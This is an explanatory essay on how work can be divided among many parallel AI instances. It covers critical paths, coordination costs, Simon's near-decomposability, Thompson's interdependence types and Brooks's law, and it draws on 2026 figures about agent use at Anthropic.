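# Dividing strategic, scientific and operational work among many AI instances: task decomposability and interdependence

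## What does it mean to divide work among AI instances?

A developer that has trained an AI model can run many copies of it at the same time. Each running copy is called an *instance* and has its own context and task. Training a leading model takes months and a huge amount of computing power, but starting another instance takes only some free hardware. Dividing work among instances means giving parts of one project to different copies, which work at the same time, roughly as a firm divides a project among its staff. The project might be scientific (finding out which of a thousand compounds kills a bacterium), strategic (planning a campaign against an opponent who is also planning) or operational (building a plant, keeping a power grid running).

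The benefit of adding AI instances depends on how much each part of the work relies on the results of other parts. A thousand instances could read a thousand unrelated case files in the time one instance needs to read a single file, but they would be almost no help with a calculation in which every line needs the result of the line before. Most real projects include both kinds of work.

### What copies share and what they do not

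Instances of one model share its *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to input. They therefore share its skills, general knowledge and dispositions, such as how cautious it tends to be, which approaches it tries first and which kinds of error it tends to miss. A thousand instances all start with the same ability, unlike a thousand newly hired engineers, who vary widely in ability and many of whom need training.

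Instances do not share their *context*, which is the instructions each has been given, the files it has opened and the results it has obtained so far. In this respect they are more like colleagues than parts of a single mind. If one instance finds out after six hours that a measuring tool gives wrong readings, the others will keep trusting the tool until that instance writes the finding down and they read it. Two copies that were identical in the morning can have quite different, incomplete understandings of the same project by evening.

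*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a project that depended on such exchanges. Anthropic gave a group of *agents* (instances that can take actions such as running code) an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and passed findings to other agents working in parallel. Anthropic scored results by how much they closed the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of computing. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys.

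### Labour and time

Those 800 hours are the total across all the agents. One agent working nonstop would have needed about 33 days to do that much labour, while eight working in parallel could have done it in a little over four. *Work* here means the total labour a job takes, summed over everyone who does it. *Wall-clock time* is the time that passes between the start and the end of the job.

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, each of which takes an AI instance one day. Four must be done in order: draft a design, simulate it, correct it based on the simulation, and write the final specification. The other six are surveys of rival products, which any instance can do on any day. One instance would take ten days to finish the job. Adding more instances can shorten this, but the job will still take at least four days because that is the length of the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps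 that must follow one another.

| Instances | Wall-clock time (days) | Speedup | Idle instance-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 2.5 | 3,999,990 |

*Speedup* is the wall-clock time with one instance divided by the wall-clock time with many. Let W be the work, C the length of the critical path and T(p) the wall-clock time with p instances. Then T(p) ≥ W/p, because p instances do at most p days of work per day, and T(p) ≥ C, because adding instances does not shorten the critical path. The speedup therefore cannot exceed W/C, which here is 10/4 = 2.5, and three instances are enough to reach it.

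The way tasks depend on each other can make a job take longer than both of these floors. Suppose the surveys cannot begin until the draft design exists, because the draft determines which products count as rivals, and the specification has to take all six surveys into account. Then only one task is available on the first day and only one on the last, which leaves eight for the days in between. Three instances need three days for those eight, so the whole job takes five days. A fourth instance would bring it back to four.

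Speeding up one instance can save more time than adding instances. A single instance running at four times the speed finishes all ten tasks in two and a half days. No number of ordinary instances can match that, because the extra speed also shortens every task in the chain.

*Latency* is the delay between an action and its result, and neither extra labour nor faster work by itself shortens it. If the simulation takes an instance a day to set up and then runs for three days on a supercomputer, the critical path grows from four days to seven. A lone instance can still finish in ten days, because it can write surveys while it waits. For a team, the best possible speedup falls from 2.5 to about 1.4. Even the instance with fourfold speed now needs four days, including the three days the simulation runs, during which it can write surveys. Some delays outside the laboratory are even harder to shorten.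 Anthropic gives the examples that greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed, or bring forward an election whose date a constitution sets.

*Coordination cost* is the time and labour spent on assigning, communicating, waiting and merging rather than on the task itself. If the original ten tasks also require half a day at the start to brief the instances and half a day at the end to combine their results, three instances take five days, as long as two would take without that overhead. Total labour also rises. The amount of coordination needed depends heavily on whether the parts simply add up, pass results from one to the next, or repeatedly force changes on each other.

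At Anthropic, much of the delay in work done by AI agents now comes from waiting for people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input, and that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The 80% is a share of the delays, so it doesn't show how much of an agent's day is spent waiting. It is consistent, though, with Anthropic's account in June that human review of code had become a bottleneck. Anthropic presented this as a case of Amdahl's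 law, by which the part of a process that has not sped up limits the pace of the whole.

### Three ways to use many copies

A developer with many AI instances can divide a job among them, give them all the same task and keep the best result, or have some check the work of others. These three uses affect time and quality differently, and people who make claims about what "a million copies" could achieve often don't say which use they mean.

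When instances divide a job, each does a different part, and the benefit is that the job finishes in less wall-clock time. The critical path and the time spent coordinating limit how much time this saves, as the ten tasks illustrate.

When several instances independently attempt the same job, the total labour multiplies and each attempt takes as long as before, but the chance of success rises. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.1, ten attempts give a 65% chance and 44 give 99%. Parallel attempts can also save time when the alternative is for one instance to keep retrying. At the same q, one instance making one attempt a day would take ten days on average to succeed, whereas ten instances each making one attempt a day would take about a day and a half.

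That formula may not fit copies of one model, though, because they share their weights and therefore many of their failures. A model that solves 10% of a set of problems might have a one-in-ten chance on each, in which case repetition works as the formula predicts. Or it might be able to solve a tenth of the problems and unable to solve the rest, however many times it tries. Most real sets of problems presumably lie between these extremes. Developers can vary the instructions or the starting material to make attempts differ more, but this cannot give a copy a skill that the weights lack.

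Repeating a task also requires a way to recognise the best result. In one test that Anthropic runs on each new model, the model has to make a piece of training code run faster without failing a fixed set of correctness checks. A program could run the checks on a thousand attempts and rank those that pass by speed, with no human involved. Ranking a thousand plans for a negotiation is much harder, and judging them may take more work than writing them.

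Checking uses instances to find errors in finished work. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic says engineers wrote that code, so the result is evidence that a model can catch human mistakes, but weaker evidence about copies checking copies, where author and reviewer may overlook the same thing. Checking also usually lengthens the critical path, because review can't start until there is work to review. But it makes the work more reliable, which can matter more than the delay on a long chain of steps, because an uncaught early mistake spoils everything after it.

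### From many copies to a decisive advantage

Large numbers of instances are already at work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Its figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If that number of agents held around the clock, they worked 720,000 hours a day, the same total as 90,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

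That measures labour. It doesn't show how many of the agents were working on the same job, how many were waiting for an answer, or how much sooner the work was finished with 30,000 agents than it would have been with 3,000. The agents also did not work independently of humans. Mint reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises, and that it works fully autonomously in none of the areas measured.

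Numbers like these matter for AI governance mainly because some people expect them to lead to a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in power large enough for a state, a company or an AI system to prevail over all rivals. A developer that compresses ten years of weapons research into one has this advantage only if its rivals have not done the same and cannot respond in time. The argument is that whoever controls a capable model can run millions of instances, that those instances amount to more expert labour than any country has, and that this much labour would produce decades of progress before anyone else could react. It is disputed whether such a lead would come from the mass of parallel labour or from a few insights that have to follow one another.

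The argument assumes that labour turns into progress at a good rate. Anthropic's figures show how much that rate can vary with what is counted. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The median respondent in a March poll of 130 research staff put the gain in output at about four times, and the company expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026) points out that coding is only part of research. He estimates from his models that coding agents more than double a researcher's effective output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. His note gives his own view, and others at the evaluation organisation METR disagree with it.

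Making researchers faster does not speed up research by the same amount, since experiments need computing power and time. Estimates of the difference vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall AI progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. It contrasts this with Anthropic's statement that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift then observed. The essay takes this to mean perhaps a fortyfold uplift, which it finds hard to believe.

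The best outside evidence so far favours the lower number, with some reservations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger thezvi quotes its conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and that the use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. No published estimate of the gain in labour comes near fortyfold. If the use of 30,000 agents at a time goes with a doubling of the pace, each additional copy adds little,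 and it may well add even less in work that has no clear specification.

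## When does a problem come apart into nearly separate parts?

Discussions of which jobs divide well usually start with Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon was an economist and one of the first AI researchers, and his essay is about complex systems in general, from molecules to governments. A version of it is the last chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996).

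Simon called a system *decomposable* if its parts do not affect one another, and *nearly decomposable* if they do, but much more weakly than the elements within each part affect one another. A company is roughly like this, since people usually have more to do with others in their own department than with people elsewhere. Simon claimed that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and that over a long period the others affect it only through some overall quantity, such as an average.

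### Fast inside, slow between

His illustration is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at many different temperatures, those in the same room will be about equally warm within a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature. Once each room has evened out, one temperature reading per room is enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change from then on.

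The Simon–Ando theorem, from *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961), shows that when the links between parts are weak enough, the system behaves like a set of independent subsystems plus one small system with a single variable for each subsystem.

A building with two rooms of two cubicles each is small enough to work through by hand. At every step, multiply the four temperatures by the matrix

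P = (1 − ε)B + εJ

where B replaces each temperature with the average of its room, J replaces each with the average of all four cubicles, and ε is the strength of the link between the rooms. With ε = 0.02, a cubicle's new temperature is 98% its room's average and 2% the building's average.

Each step multiplies certain temperature patterns by a constant factor, and these factors are the eigenvalues of P. If all four cubicles are equally warm, nothing changes, so one eigenvalue is 1. If the rooms differ but each is uniform inside, B preserves the difference and J removes it, so each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ε. Both B and J remove any difference between two cubicles in the same room, which gives an eigenvalue of 0 for each room. The four eigenvalues are therefore 1, 1 − ε, 0 and 0.

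| Steps | Room A, cubicle 1 | Room A, cubicle 2 | Room B, cubicle 1 | Room B, cubicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.00° | 20.00° | 15.00° | 5.00° |
| 1 | 24.85° | 24.85° | 10.15° | 10.15° |
| 34 | 21.27° | 21.27° | 13.73° | 13.73° |
| 100 | 18.49° | 18.49° | 16.51° | 16.51° |

Differences inside a room vanish in one step, while the difference between the rooms takes about 34 steps to halve, because 0.98³⁴ is about 0.5. For small ε, the halving time is roughly 0.69/ε, so a link ten times as strong cuts it to about a tenth.

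Now suppose that each room is a team's area of work and each step is a day. Members of a team need to talk to each other daily, but the two teams can go much longer without talking. Team A needs only one number from team B, which is room B's average temperature. If team A gets that number once every ten days and uses the old figure in between, its calculation for its own room is off by 0.06 degrees after ten days. If it waits 34 days, the error is 0.6 degrees. If it ignores room B completely for 34 days, the error is 3.7 degrees.

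Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related the accuracy of the approximation to both the strongest coupling between groups and how firmly each group holds together internally. A room with a thick wall through the middle, for example, would take a long time to reach an even temperature, and until then one thermometer would misrepresent it.

The example also assumes that the links are fixed and that influence passes along them gradually, but teams of AI instances often affect each other suddenly. For example, if one team finds that a shared measuring tool is faulty, the others need to know before the next ten-day average, even if the teams have rarely had anything to tell each other.

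### The watchmakers and the safe

Simon's best-known argument is a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Tempus's watches hold together only when complete, so if the phone rings while he is working on one, he has to start it again. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only the unfinished piece he is working on.

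Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Completing an assembly of n parts then takes an average of (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01 additions, including those that are lost. Tempus, with n = 1,000, needs about 2.3 million additions per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 additions for each assembly of ten, and he makes 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), so he needs about 1,174 additions. At one addition a minute without rest, Hora finishes a watch in about 20 hours and Tempus in about 4.4 years.

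That makes Hora about 2,000 times as fast. Simon estimated about 4,000 because he counted only five parts for each of Hora's attempts. Five is about right for an interrupted attempt, but nine out of ten of Hora's attempts reach all ten parts.

Hora is faster because he keeps the subassemblies he has finished, not because he has help, since both men work alone. But his design would also let him use helpers. A hundred workers could build the hundred small subassemblies at the same time, and if nobody interrupted them, a watch would take 30 additions in sequence instead of 1,110. Tempus's helpers could only start watches of their own. If a hundred of them raced, the first finished watch would take about 24,000 additions per worker, still some twenty times as long as Hora needs by himself. Simon gives Hora a watch that already divides in the right places, so the parable doesn't explain where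 his design came from.

Simon's essay also describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Opening it by blind trial would take about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, about 500 attempts are enough. A million workers, each with a copy of the silent safe, would still need about fifty trillion attempts each. The click reduces the attempts needed far more than the extra workers do because it lets someone check one dial without having solved the other nine. A project can have obvious components but lack such a signal, and then the teams working on them can't tell whether they are making progress.

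### Drawing the dependencies

Engineers use a *design structure matrix* to see where a project might divide. They list the same tasks or design choices down the side and across the top, and mark each cell where the row's item depends on the column's. The matrix below is for a small drone.

| | Wing | Body | Motor | Sensors | Processor | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | – | x | x | | | |
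| Body | x | – | x | x | | |
| Motor | x | x | – | | | |
| Sensors | | | | – | x | x |
| Processor | | | | x | – | x |
| Software | | | | x | x | – |

Of the 13 marks, 12 fall inside two blocks, one for the airframe and one for the electronics. The remaining mark is there because the body must have room for the sensors. If each block went to a separate team, the teams would have to agree only on the size of the sensor bay, which they might settle in advance. If the manager instead gave the wing, body and sensors to one team and the motor, processor and software to the other, eight of the 13 dependencies would run between teams, and the same number of people doing the same work would have far more to discuss.

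The matrix records which choices depend on each other but not how much the dependence matters. To study that, researchers often use *NK models*, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed. In these models, a design consists of N yes-or-no choices, and each choice contributes a score that depends on its own setting and on the settings of K others. The computer draws these scores at random between 0 and 1, and the design's value is their average.

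When K = 0, settling each choice on its own produces the best possible design. When K = N − 1, changing any choice changes every score. A team that improves one choice at a time can then get stuck on a *local peak*, a design that no single change would improve even though better designs exist. With K = N − 1, a design and the N designs one change away from it are all equally likely to be the best of that group, so the chance that a design is a local peak is 1/(N + 1). There are 2ᴺ designs, so eight fully linked choices have 256/9, or about 28, local peaks on average.

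### What a wrong division costs

Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, used a model of this kind to study what happens when designers misjudge how many parts a problem has. They kept the random scores but arranged the links so that 30 choices formed five groups of six, with strong links inside groups and weak ones between them. The designers, unaware of this grouping, split the choices into 1, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 or 30 equal modules. In each period, the model changed one choice in every module and kept the change if that module's own score rose, regardless of the effect on other modules.

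A random design scores about 0.5. After 100 periods, designers with the correct five modules had reached 0.680. Those who left the problem whole had reached 0.663 and were still improving slowly, reaching 0.685 by period 1,000. Those who split it into 30 modules fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575 and made almost no progress after the tenth period, because changes that improved one module kept harming its neighbours.

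Leaving the problem whole therefore slowed the work but hardly reduced its quality. Part of the delay came from the setup, in which an undivided team tried one change per period while five modules tried five. More time did not make up for splitting the problem too finely. Small errors in the number of modules did little damage, and three or six modules did about as well as five.

Ethiraj and Levinthal then let ten firms copy whole modules from one another when the copied version scored better. This resembles running several complete versions of a project and combining the best parts, which is easy to do with AI instances. Copying raised the best score to 0.718, but splitting too finely still did more harm than not splitting at all. In their fitted trends, leaving the problem whole lowered the score by about 0.02, and splitting it into 30 modules lowered it by about 0.19. Copying helped little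 with very small modules because the modules around each one kept changing, so a module that had worked well in one design often didn't suit the next.

The modules in this model never exchange warnings about harmful changes, but AI instances could. So the results best describe the harm from a wrong division when nobody checks how a change affects the whole system.

*Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions* (Rivkin and Siggelkow, 2006) describes a simulation in which eight choices formed two independent groups of four. The best results came from giving each of two departments half of each group and having a coordinator decide which proposals to accept. The same split without a coordinator gave the worst results. The more obvious arrangement, giving each department one whole group, performed the same with or without a coordinator.

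The reason is that even an independent group of four linked choices has about three local peaks, and a department working alone tends to stop at the first one it reaches. With the crossed split, changes in one department keep disturbing the other, so both have to go on searching, and the coordinator rejects changes that would hurt the whole. Rivkin and Siggelkow think this may help explain why Toyota kept its traditional departments under strong chief engineers while American carmakers reorganised around separate modules.

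This advantage depends on departments looking at only a few small changes at a time. A department with four yes-or-no choices has only 16 combinations to try. If it tried them all, it would find the best one, and no other division could beat the clean split. AI instances that search widely with little effort might have much less use for a deliberately awkward division than Toyota does, at least where each part is small enough to search thoroughly.

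In another simulation, all eight choices affected one another, so there was no good place to divide them. An undivided firm did better than a divided one at first but worse in the long run, because it settled on a design too early. A firm that worked as two departments for 50 periods and then merged them did best, except when it started close to the best design. In that case, staying undivided throughout worked better. An early period of separate work can therefore help even on tightly linked problems by widening the search, but someone still has to bring the pieces together afterwards.

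### Finding the division is also work

In all these simulations the researchers know the problem's true structure, but a project team usually has to discover it. The main objection to relying on decomposition is that the team may have to solve much of a problem to learn where it divides. In that case most instances will wait while one or a few identify the parts.

Intel divided the design of its Itanium processor into modules that turned out to depend on one another. Ethiraj and Levinthal quote a press account of the project, which involved up to 500 people. The architects gave the modules to separate groups, who did not know exactly how the modules would fit together. When the team first combined them in mid-1996, the chip was too large to manufacture economically, and the modules kept growing as the groups refined them. A new manufacturing process solved the size problem but added several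 months. Engineers then found that speeding up slow signals in one module upset the timing in others, so a change in one place could create work for several hundred people.

Trying every possible division is impractical, because there are about 11 quadrillion ways to put 30 choices into five groups of six. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite research showing that finding the best division is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

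Still, their own results weaken this objection, because a roughly correct division did about as well as the true one. Many instances can also help find the dependencies. They could score one complete design with 30 choices as it is, with each choice changed, and with each pair of choices changed. If the effect of changing two choices together differs from the sum of their separate effects, the two are linked. This takes 466 scores (1 + 30 + 435), which can all be done in parallel. In an NK model, this would reveal every link.

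The method works only if a whole design is quick to score. A software team with good automatic tests might do it overnight. The Itanium team could not, because it had no complete chip to score until the modules existed, and the timing problems appeared only after the size problem was solved. The objection is therefore strongest for the first project of its kind, where testing a whole design is slow or expensive, and much weaker for the tenth. Simon counted previous experience as one of the two main ways people avoid blind search, and reusing a division that worked last time is an obvious example.

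### Is the world mostly like this?

Simon thought that near-decomposability was common, although he accepted that almost none of the systems one could write down have it. His main reason for expecting it in nature was that, as in the parable, complex things form far faster from stable smaller things, so most of the complex things we find formed that way.

He also pointed to limits on how much anything can interact. Atoms use up most of their capacity for strong bonds in forming molecules, which leaves only weak forces between molecules. People can hold only one conversation at a time, so they deal closely with only a few others. He noted exceptions, such as consumers, who have strong links to nearly every industry in an economy. He also admitted that we might notice mainly the complex systems that divide, since one that did not might be too hard for us to understand.

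His limit on conversation applies less clearly to AI instances. Software can send the same message to thousands of them at once, so they have less need to form small groups. But each instance still has to process what it receives, and broadcasting messages does not make a problem easier to divide.

A more serious doubt is that his reasons may not apply to problems that involve an opponent. Evolution favours organisms whose parts work fairly independently, and engineers choose designs that they can manage. But nobody chooses a war or a commercial rivalry because it is easy to divide, and an opponent may gain by making it harder to divide.

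Suppose two teams are each building a sea wall. Storms hit both places regardless of how strong the walls are, so each team can reduce the expected storm damage without knowing anything about the other team. But if an enemy can see both walls and will attack the weaker one, further work on the stronger wall achieves nothing. The construction tasks are the same in both cases, but when the danger is an enemy, the value of each team's work depends on what the other has done.

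Even then, the teams can do much of the work separately. Each can pour its own concrete knowing only how strong the other wall is. But they have to decide together where to spend the next month's money, and the planners have to reconsider that decision as often as the enemy can change targets. That might be once a year if the enemy is slow, but if the enemy can move in hours, the teams would have to consult almost constantly, even though the walls take months to build.

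Simon applied his argument to conquest, though he called the idea fanciful and left historians to judge it. Alexander the Great built his empire largely out of states that were already stable, and when he died it broke up into some of those same states. He had much more trouble on the Scythian and Indian frontiers, where he found no large stable states to take over. This suggests that some contested undertakings do divide into durable pieces, but the evidence is a handful of examples chosen to fit the theory.

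The management researchers Pil and Cohen argue that modular products are easier to imitate because rivals can see more clearly how each part contributes to performance. They also argue that the same simplicity helps the original firm improve its product faster. A cleanly divided project might therefore help a developer gain a lead sooner but make that lead harder to keep.

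## How does the type of dependence determine the coordination needed?

Even in a well-divided project, some parts still depend on each other, and some of these dependencies take far more effort to manage than others. The sociologist James Thompson gave the standard explanation in *Organizations in Action* (1967). He distinguished three ways in which the parts of an organisation can depend on each other, and matched each with the coordination method that takes the least effort.

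An aircraft maker has work of all three kinds. Suppose it has to translate a library of 5,000 maintenance manuals. Each finished manual adds to the library, but no translator needs another's work to start. Thompson called this *pooled interdependence*. Standard rules are enough to coordinate it, such as a list of approved terms so that every manual uses the same name for the same bolt. Rispens (2006), in *Multiple Interdependencies and Workgroup Effectiveness*, gives the example of bank clerks, who follow set procedures when customers deposit or withdraw money.

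On the firm's production line, one station's output is the next station's input. Workers can't attach a wing until another station has built it. This is *sequential interdependence*, and it needs a plan that sets out who delivers what and when. The plan takes more effort than a list of terms because somebody has to write it and revise it when a station falls behind.

Designing the wing and the engines is harder still, because each design is an input to the other. Heavier engines need a stronger wing, a stronger wing weighs more, and a heavier aircraft needs more powerful engines. Thompson called this *reciprocal interdependence*. It needs *mutual adjustment*, in which the two teams keep telling each other about their changes and revising their own work in response.

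Suppose the wing has to weigh 6 tonnes plus half the weight of the engines, and the engines have to weigh 2 tonnes plus a fifth of the weight of the wing. If the wing team starts by assuming 2-tonne engines, it designs a 7-tonne wing. The engines then have to weigh 3.4 tonnes, which raises the wing to 7.7 tonnes, then the engines to 3.54 and the wing to 7.77. The weights settle at about 7.78 and 3.56 tonnes. Each exchange cuts the remaining error to a tenth, because a half times a fifth is a tenth. If that product were 0.9, cutting the error to a tenth would take 22 exchanges. More staff might shorten each exchange but would not reduce the number needed.

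A single designer who knew both formulas could solve them together and skip the exchanges. Thompson expected organisations to arrange themselves to reduce such exchanges. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) transcribes the relevant propositions from his book. According to these, organisations first put reciprocally dependent jobs together in one local group, then do the same for sequentially dependent jobs, and group jobs by similarity only when neither kind of dependence is present. If reciprocal dependence remains between groups, they set up task forces or project teams to handle it.

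The three types also accumulate. The wing and engine teams need common units of measurement and a deadline as well as conversation.

### How good is the evidence?

Thompson did not derive this scheme from data. Miner's *Sociological Open Systems Theory* describes Thompson's propositions as conceptual, whereas those in March and Simon's earlier book *Organizations* drew on the research available at the time.

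*Determinants of Coordination Modes within Organizations* (Van de Ven, Delbecq and Koenig, 1976) studied how work units coordinate in practice. It extended Thompson's three types with a fourth, "team", in which people work on the same problem together instead of passing it back and forth. It sorted coordination into impersonal methods (plans and rules), personal methods (such as supervision) and group methods (formal and informal meetings). Rispens reports its finding that units with more interdependent tasks needed more direct contact between colleagues and more meetings. Daft and Lengel (1986) also cite it for the finding that communication within departments rose with interdependence.

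Interdependence may not be the only reason for the extra meetings. In *A Task Contingent Model Of Work-Unit Structure*, an earlier study of 120 work units in a government employment agency, Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974) explained differences in structure by how difficult and variable the tasks were. Interdependent tasks are often difficult and unpredictable too, so it is hard to tell which of these leads to the extra meetings.

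The 1976 result also does not show that the extra contact improves the work. Rispens found little evidence that it does, and that evidence was mixed. Argote reported in 1982 that routines became less effective as interdependence rose, as Thompson's scheme would predict, but Pennings had found only weak benefits from matching the coordination method to the type of dependence. Cheng found that coordination mattered more to the output of research units when their members depended heavily on one another. Birnbaum, who studied university research groups, found that more coordination was not associated with better performance, though he was mainly measuring its drawbacks. The scheme therefore seems more reliable as a description of the coordination different tasks need than as a guide to getting good results.

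Thompson's approach is also easier to apply when managers know the dependencies in advance. Thompson could largely assume that they did, but Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020), in *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design*, argue that people now often discover how their tasks are linked while doing them. The best way to coordinate can also change during a project. Adler (1995), in *Interdepartmental Interdependence and Coordination*, studied development projects at nine makers of circuit boards and four of aircraft tubing, and found that departments typically changed how they coordinated as a project went on. A developer that assigns a thousand AI instances to a new problem may likewise have to change how they coordinate as the work proceeds.

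### Why mutual adjustment scales badly

A group of n workers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each worker can pair with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. Suppose a job takes 1,000 hours of labour and every pair of workers also has to talk for six minutes.

| Workers | Pairs | Hours of task work each | Hours of talk each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 100 | 0.9 | 100.9 |
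| 100 | 4,950 | 10 | 9.9 | 19.9 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1 | 99.9 | 100.9 |
| 1,000,000 | about 5 × 10¹¹ | 0.001 | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |

A thousand workers take exactly as long as ten, and a million would take more than eleven years. This case is extreme because few jobs require every pair of workers to talk.

The workers could instead all report to one coordinator, which takes only n links, but their messages would then queue at the coordinator. If a million instances each send one message a day and the coordinator spends one second on each message, it needs more than eleven days to handle a single day's messages.

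A hierarchy can spread this load, but it relieves the coordinator at the top only if most messages stay near the bottom, which requires a project that is already nearly decomposable. Suppose each coordinator oversees 100 others, so that a million instances need 10,101 coordinators on three levels. If each message goes to a random instance, 99% of messages have to pass through the top coordinator, and its queue is almost as long as it was without the hierarchy.

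### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed IBM's OS/360 operating system project, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". According to the Jargon File's *Brooks's Law*, this happens because the expected gain from splitting work among N programmers is proportional to N, while the effort of communicating and merging their work is proportional to N².

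Brooks also had more specific reasons, one being that newcomers have to learn what the project has done so far before they are useful. In a passage that Effectiviology's *Brooks’ Law* quotes, he lists the effects of training, dividing the work again and testing the whole system. He concludes that a team of three would deliver a better product sooner if its manager moved the deadline and hired nobody.

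Suppose three engineers have nine engineer-months of work left, so they will finish in three months. Their manager adds two people. One of the three engineers spends the first month training them, while the other two complete two engineer-months of work. Redividing the job among five people then undoes two engineer-months of finished work, so nine remain. The five need 1.8 months to do that work and another half a month to test the extra connections between their parts. The project now takes 3.3 months instead of three.

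The new people would have helped under different assumptions. For example, the project would have taken 2.4 months, even with the training, if it had not required redividing the work or extra testing. Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* notes that Brooks called his own law an "outrageous oversimplification".

### Depending on someone without talking to them

Counting the links between tasks can overstate how much communication a project needs. Puranam, Raveendran and Knudsen (2012), in *Organization design*, separate dependence between tasks from dependence between the people who do them. They call two tasks interdependent if doing one changes the value of doing the other. They call two workers *epistemically interdependent* if one can't choose well without predicting what the other will do. Workers can sometimes have the knowledge needed to make that prediction, called *predictive knowledge*, without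 exchanging any information.

When two crews dig a tunnel from opposite ends, their tasks are highly interdependent, because half a tunnel is useless. But if surveyors have already fixed the route, each crew can follow it without thinking about the other. If the crews may steer around hard rock, each has to predict where the other will go. They could talk every day. Or, if they have the same training and the same geological map, each could work out what it would do in the other's place, and they would need to talk only when one of them hit rock that was not on the map.

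Some human organisations already coordinate their staff mainly through standardised skills. Mintzberg (1980), in *Structure in 5's*, calls this type of organisation the professional bureaucracy. The training is long, the jobs have few formal rules, and the working units can be large. A surgeon and an anaesthetist who met that morning can operate together because each knows roughly what the other has been trained to do.

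### What identical copies change

Decker and Lesser (1994), in *Task Environment Centered Design of Organizations*, argued that the right organisation for a group of software agents depends on how their tasks are related, how uncertain their surroundings are and what the agents are like. Copies of one AI model share skills and habits, so an instance can estimate how another will approach a task by considering how it would do so itself.

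If the late software project had added two instances to its team of three, all five could have started work on the first day, because nobody would have had to spend a month training the new ones. Working at the engineers' speed, they would have finished in 2.7 months, so the additions would have helped. A new instance still has to learn the state of the project, but the developer can start it with a copy of everything in an existing instance's context. The team still has to divide the work again and test the extra connections.

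An instance may be able to predict its copy's methods but not its findings. If the instance designing the engines runs a test with an even chance of success, the instance designing the wing will guess the result correctly only half the time, however alike the two are. Conclusions that take a lot of reasoning can also be hard to predict. An instance might be able to work out what its copy will conclude after six hours of calculation, but it could need the same six hours, in which case dividing the work would save no time.

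Similarity can even cause conflicts. Two copies reading the same list of untranslated manuals may choose the same one for the same reasons. If each foresees this and moves to its second choice, they will again choose the same one. Models usually generate text with some randomness, which may lead them to choose different manuals by chance but also makes them harder to predict. A more dependable solution is to give each instance a number. If instance 17 takes manuals 17, 1,017, 2,017, 3,017 and 4,017, and the others follow the same rule, a thousand instances can divide all 5,000 manuals without exchanging messages.

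Pooled work takes much less effort to coordinate when copies of the same AI do it, because a developer can write the rules once and the copies will tend to interpret them in the same way. Someone still has to write good rules and check the results, because if one copy misreads an ambiguous instruction, many others probably will too.

Planning sequential work becomes somewhat easier. Any copy can do any stage, so the planner doesn't have to schedule around who knows how to do what. But each stage still has to wait for the one before it, and the planner still has to revise the schedule when a stage takes longer than expected.

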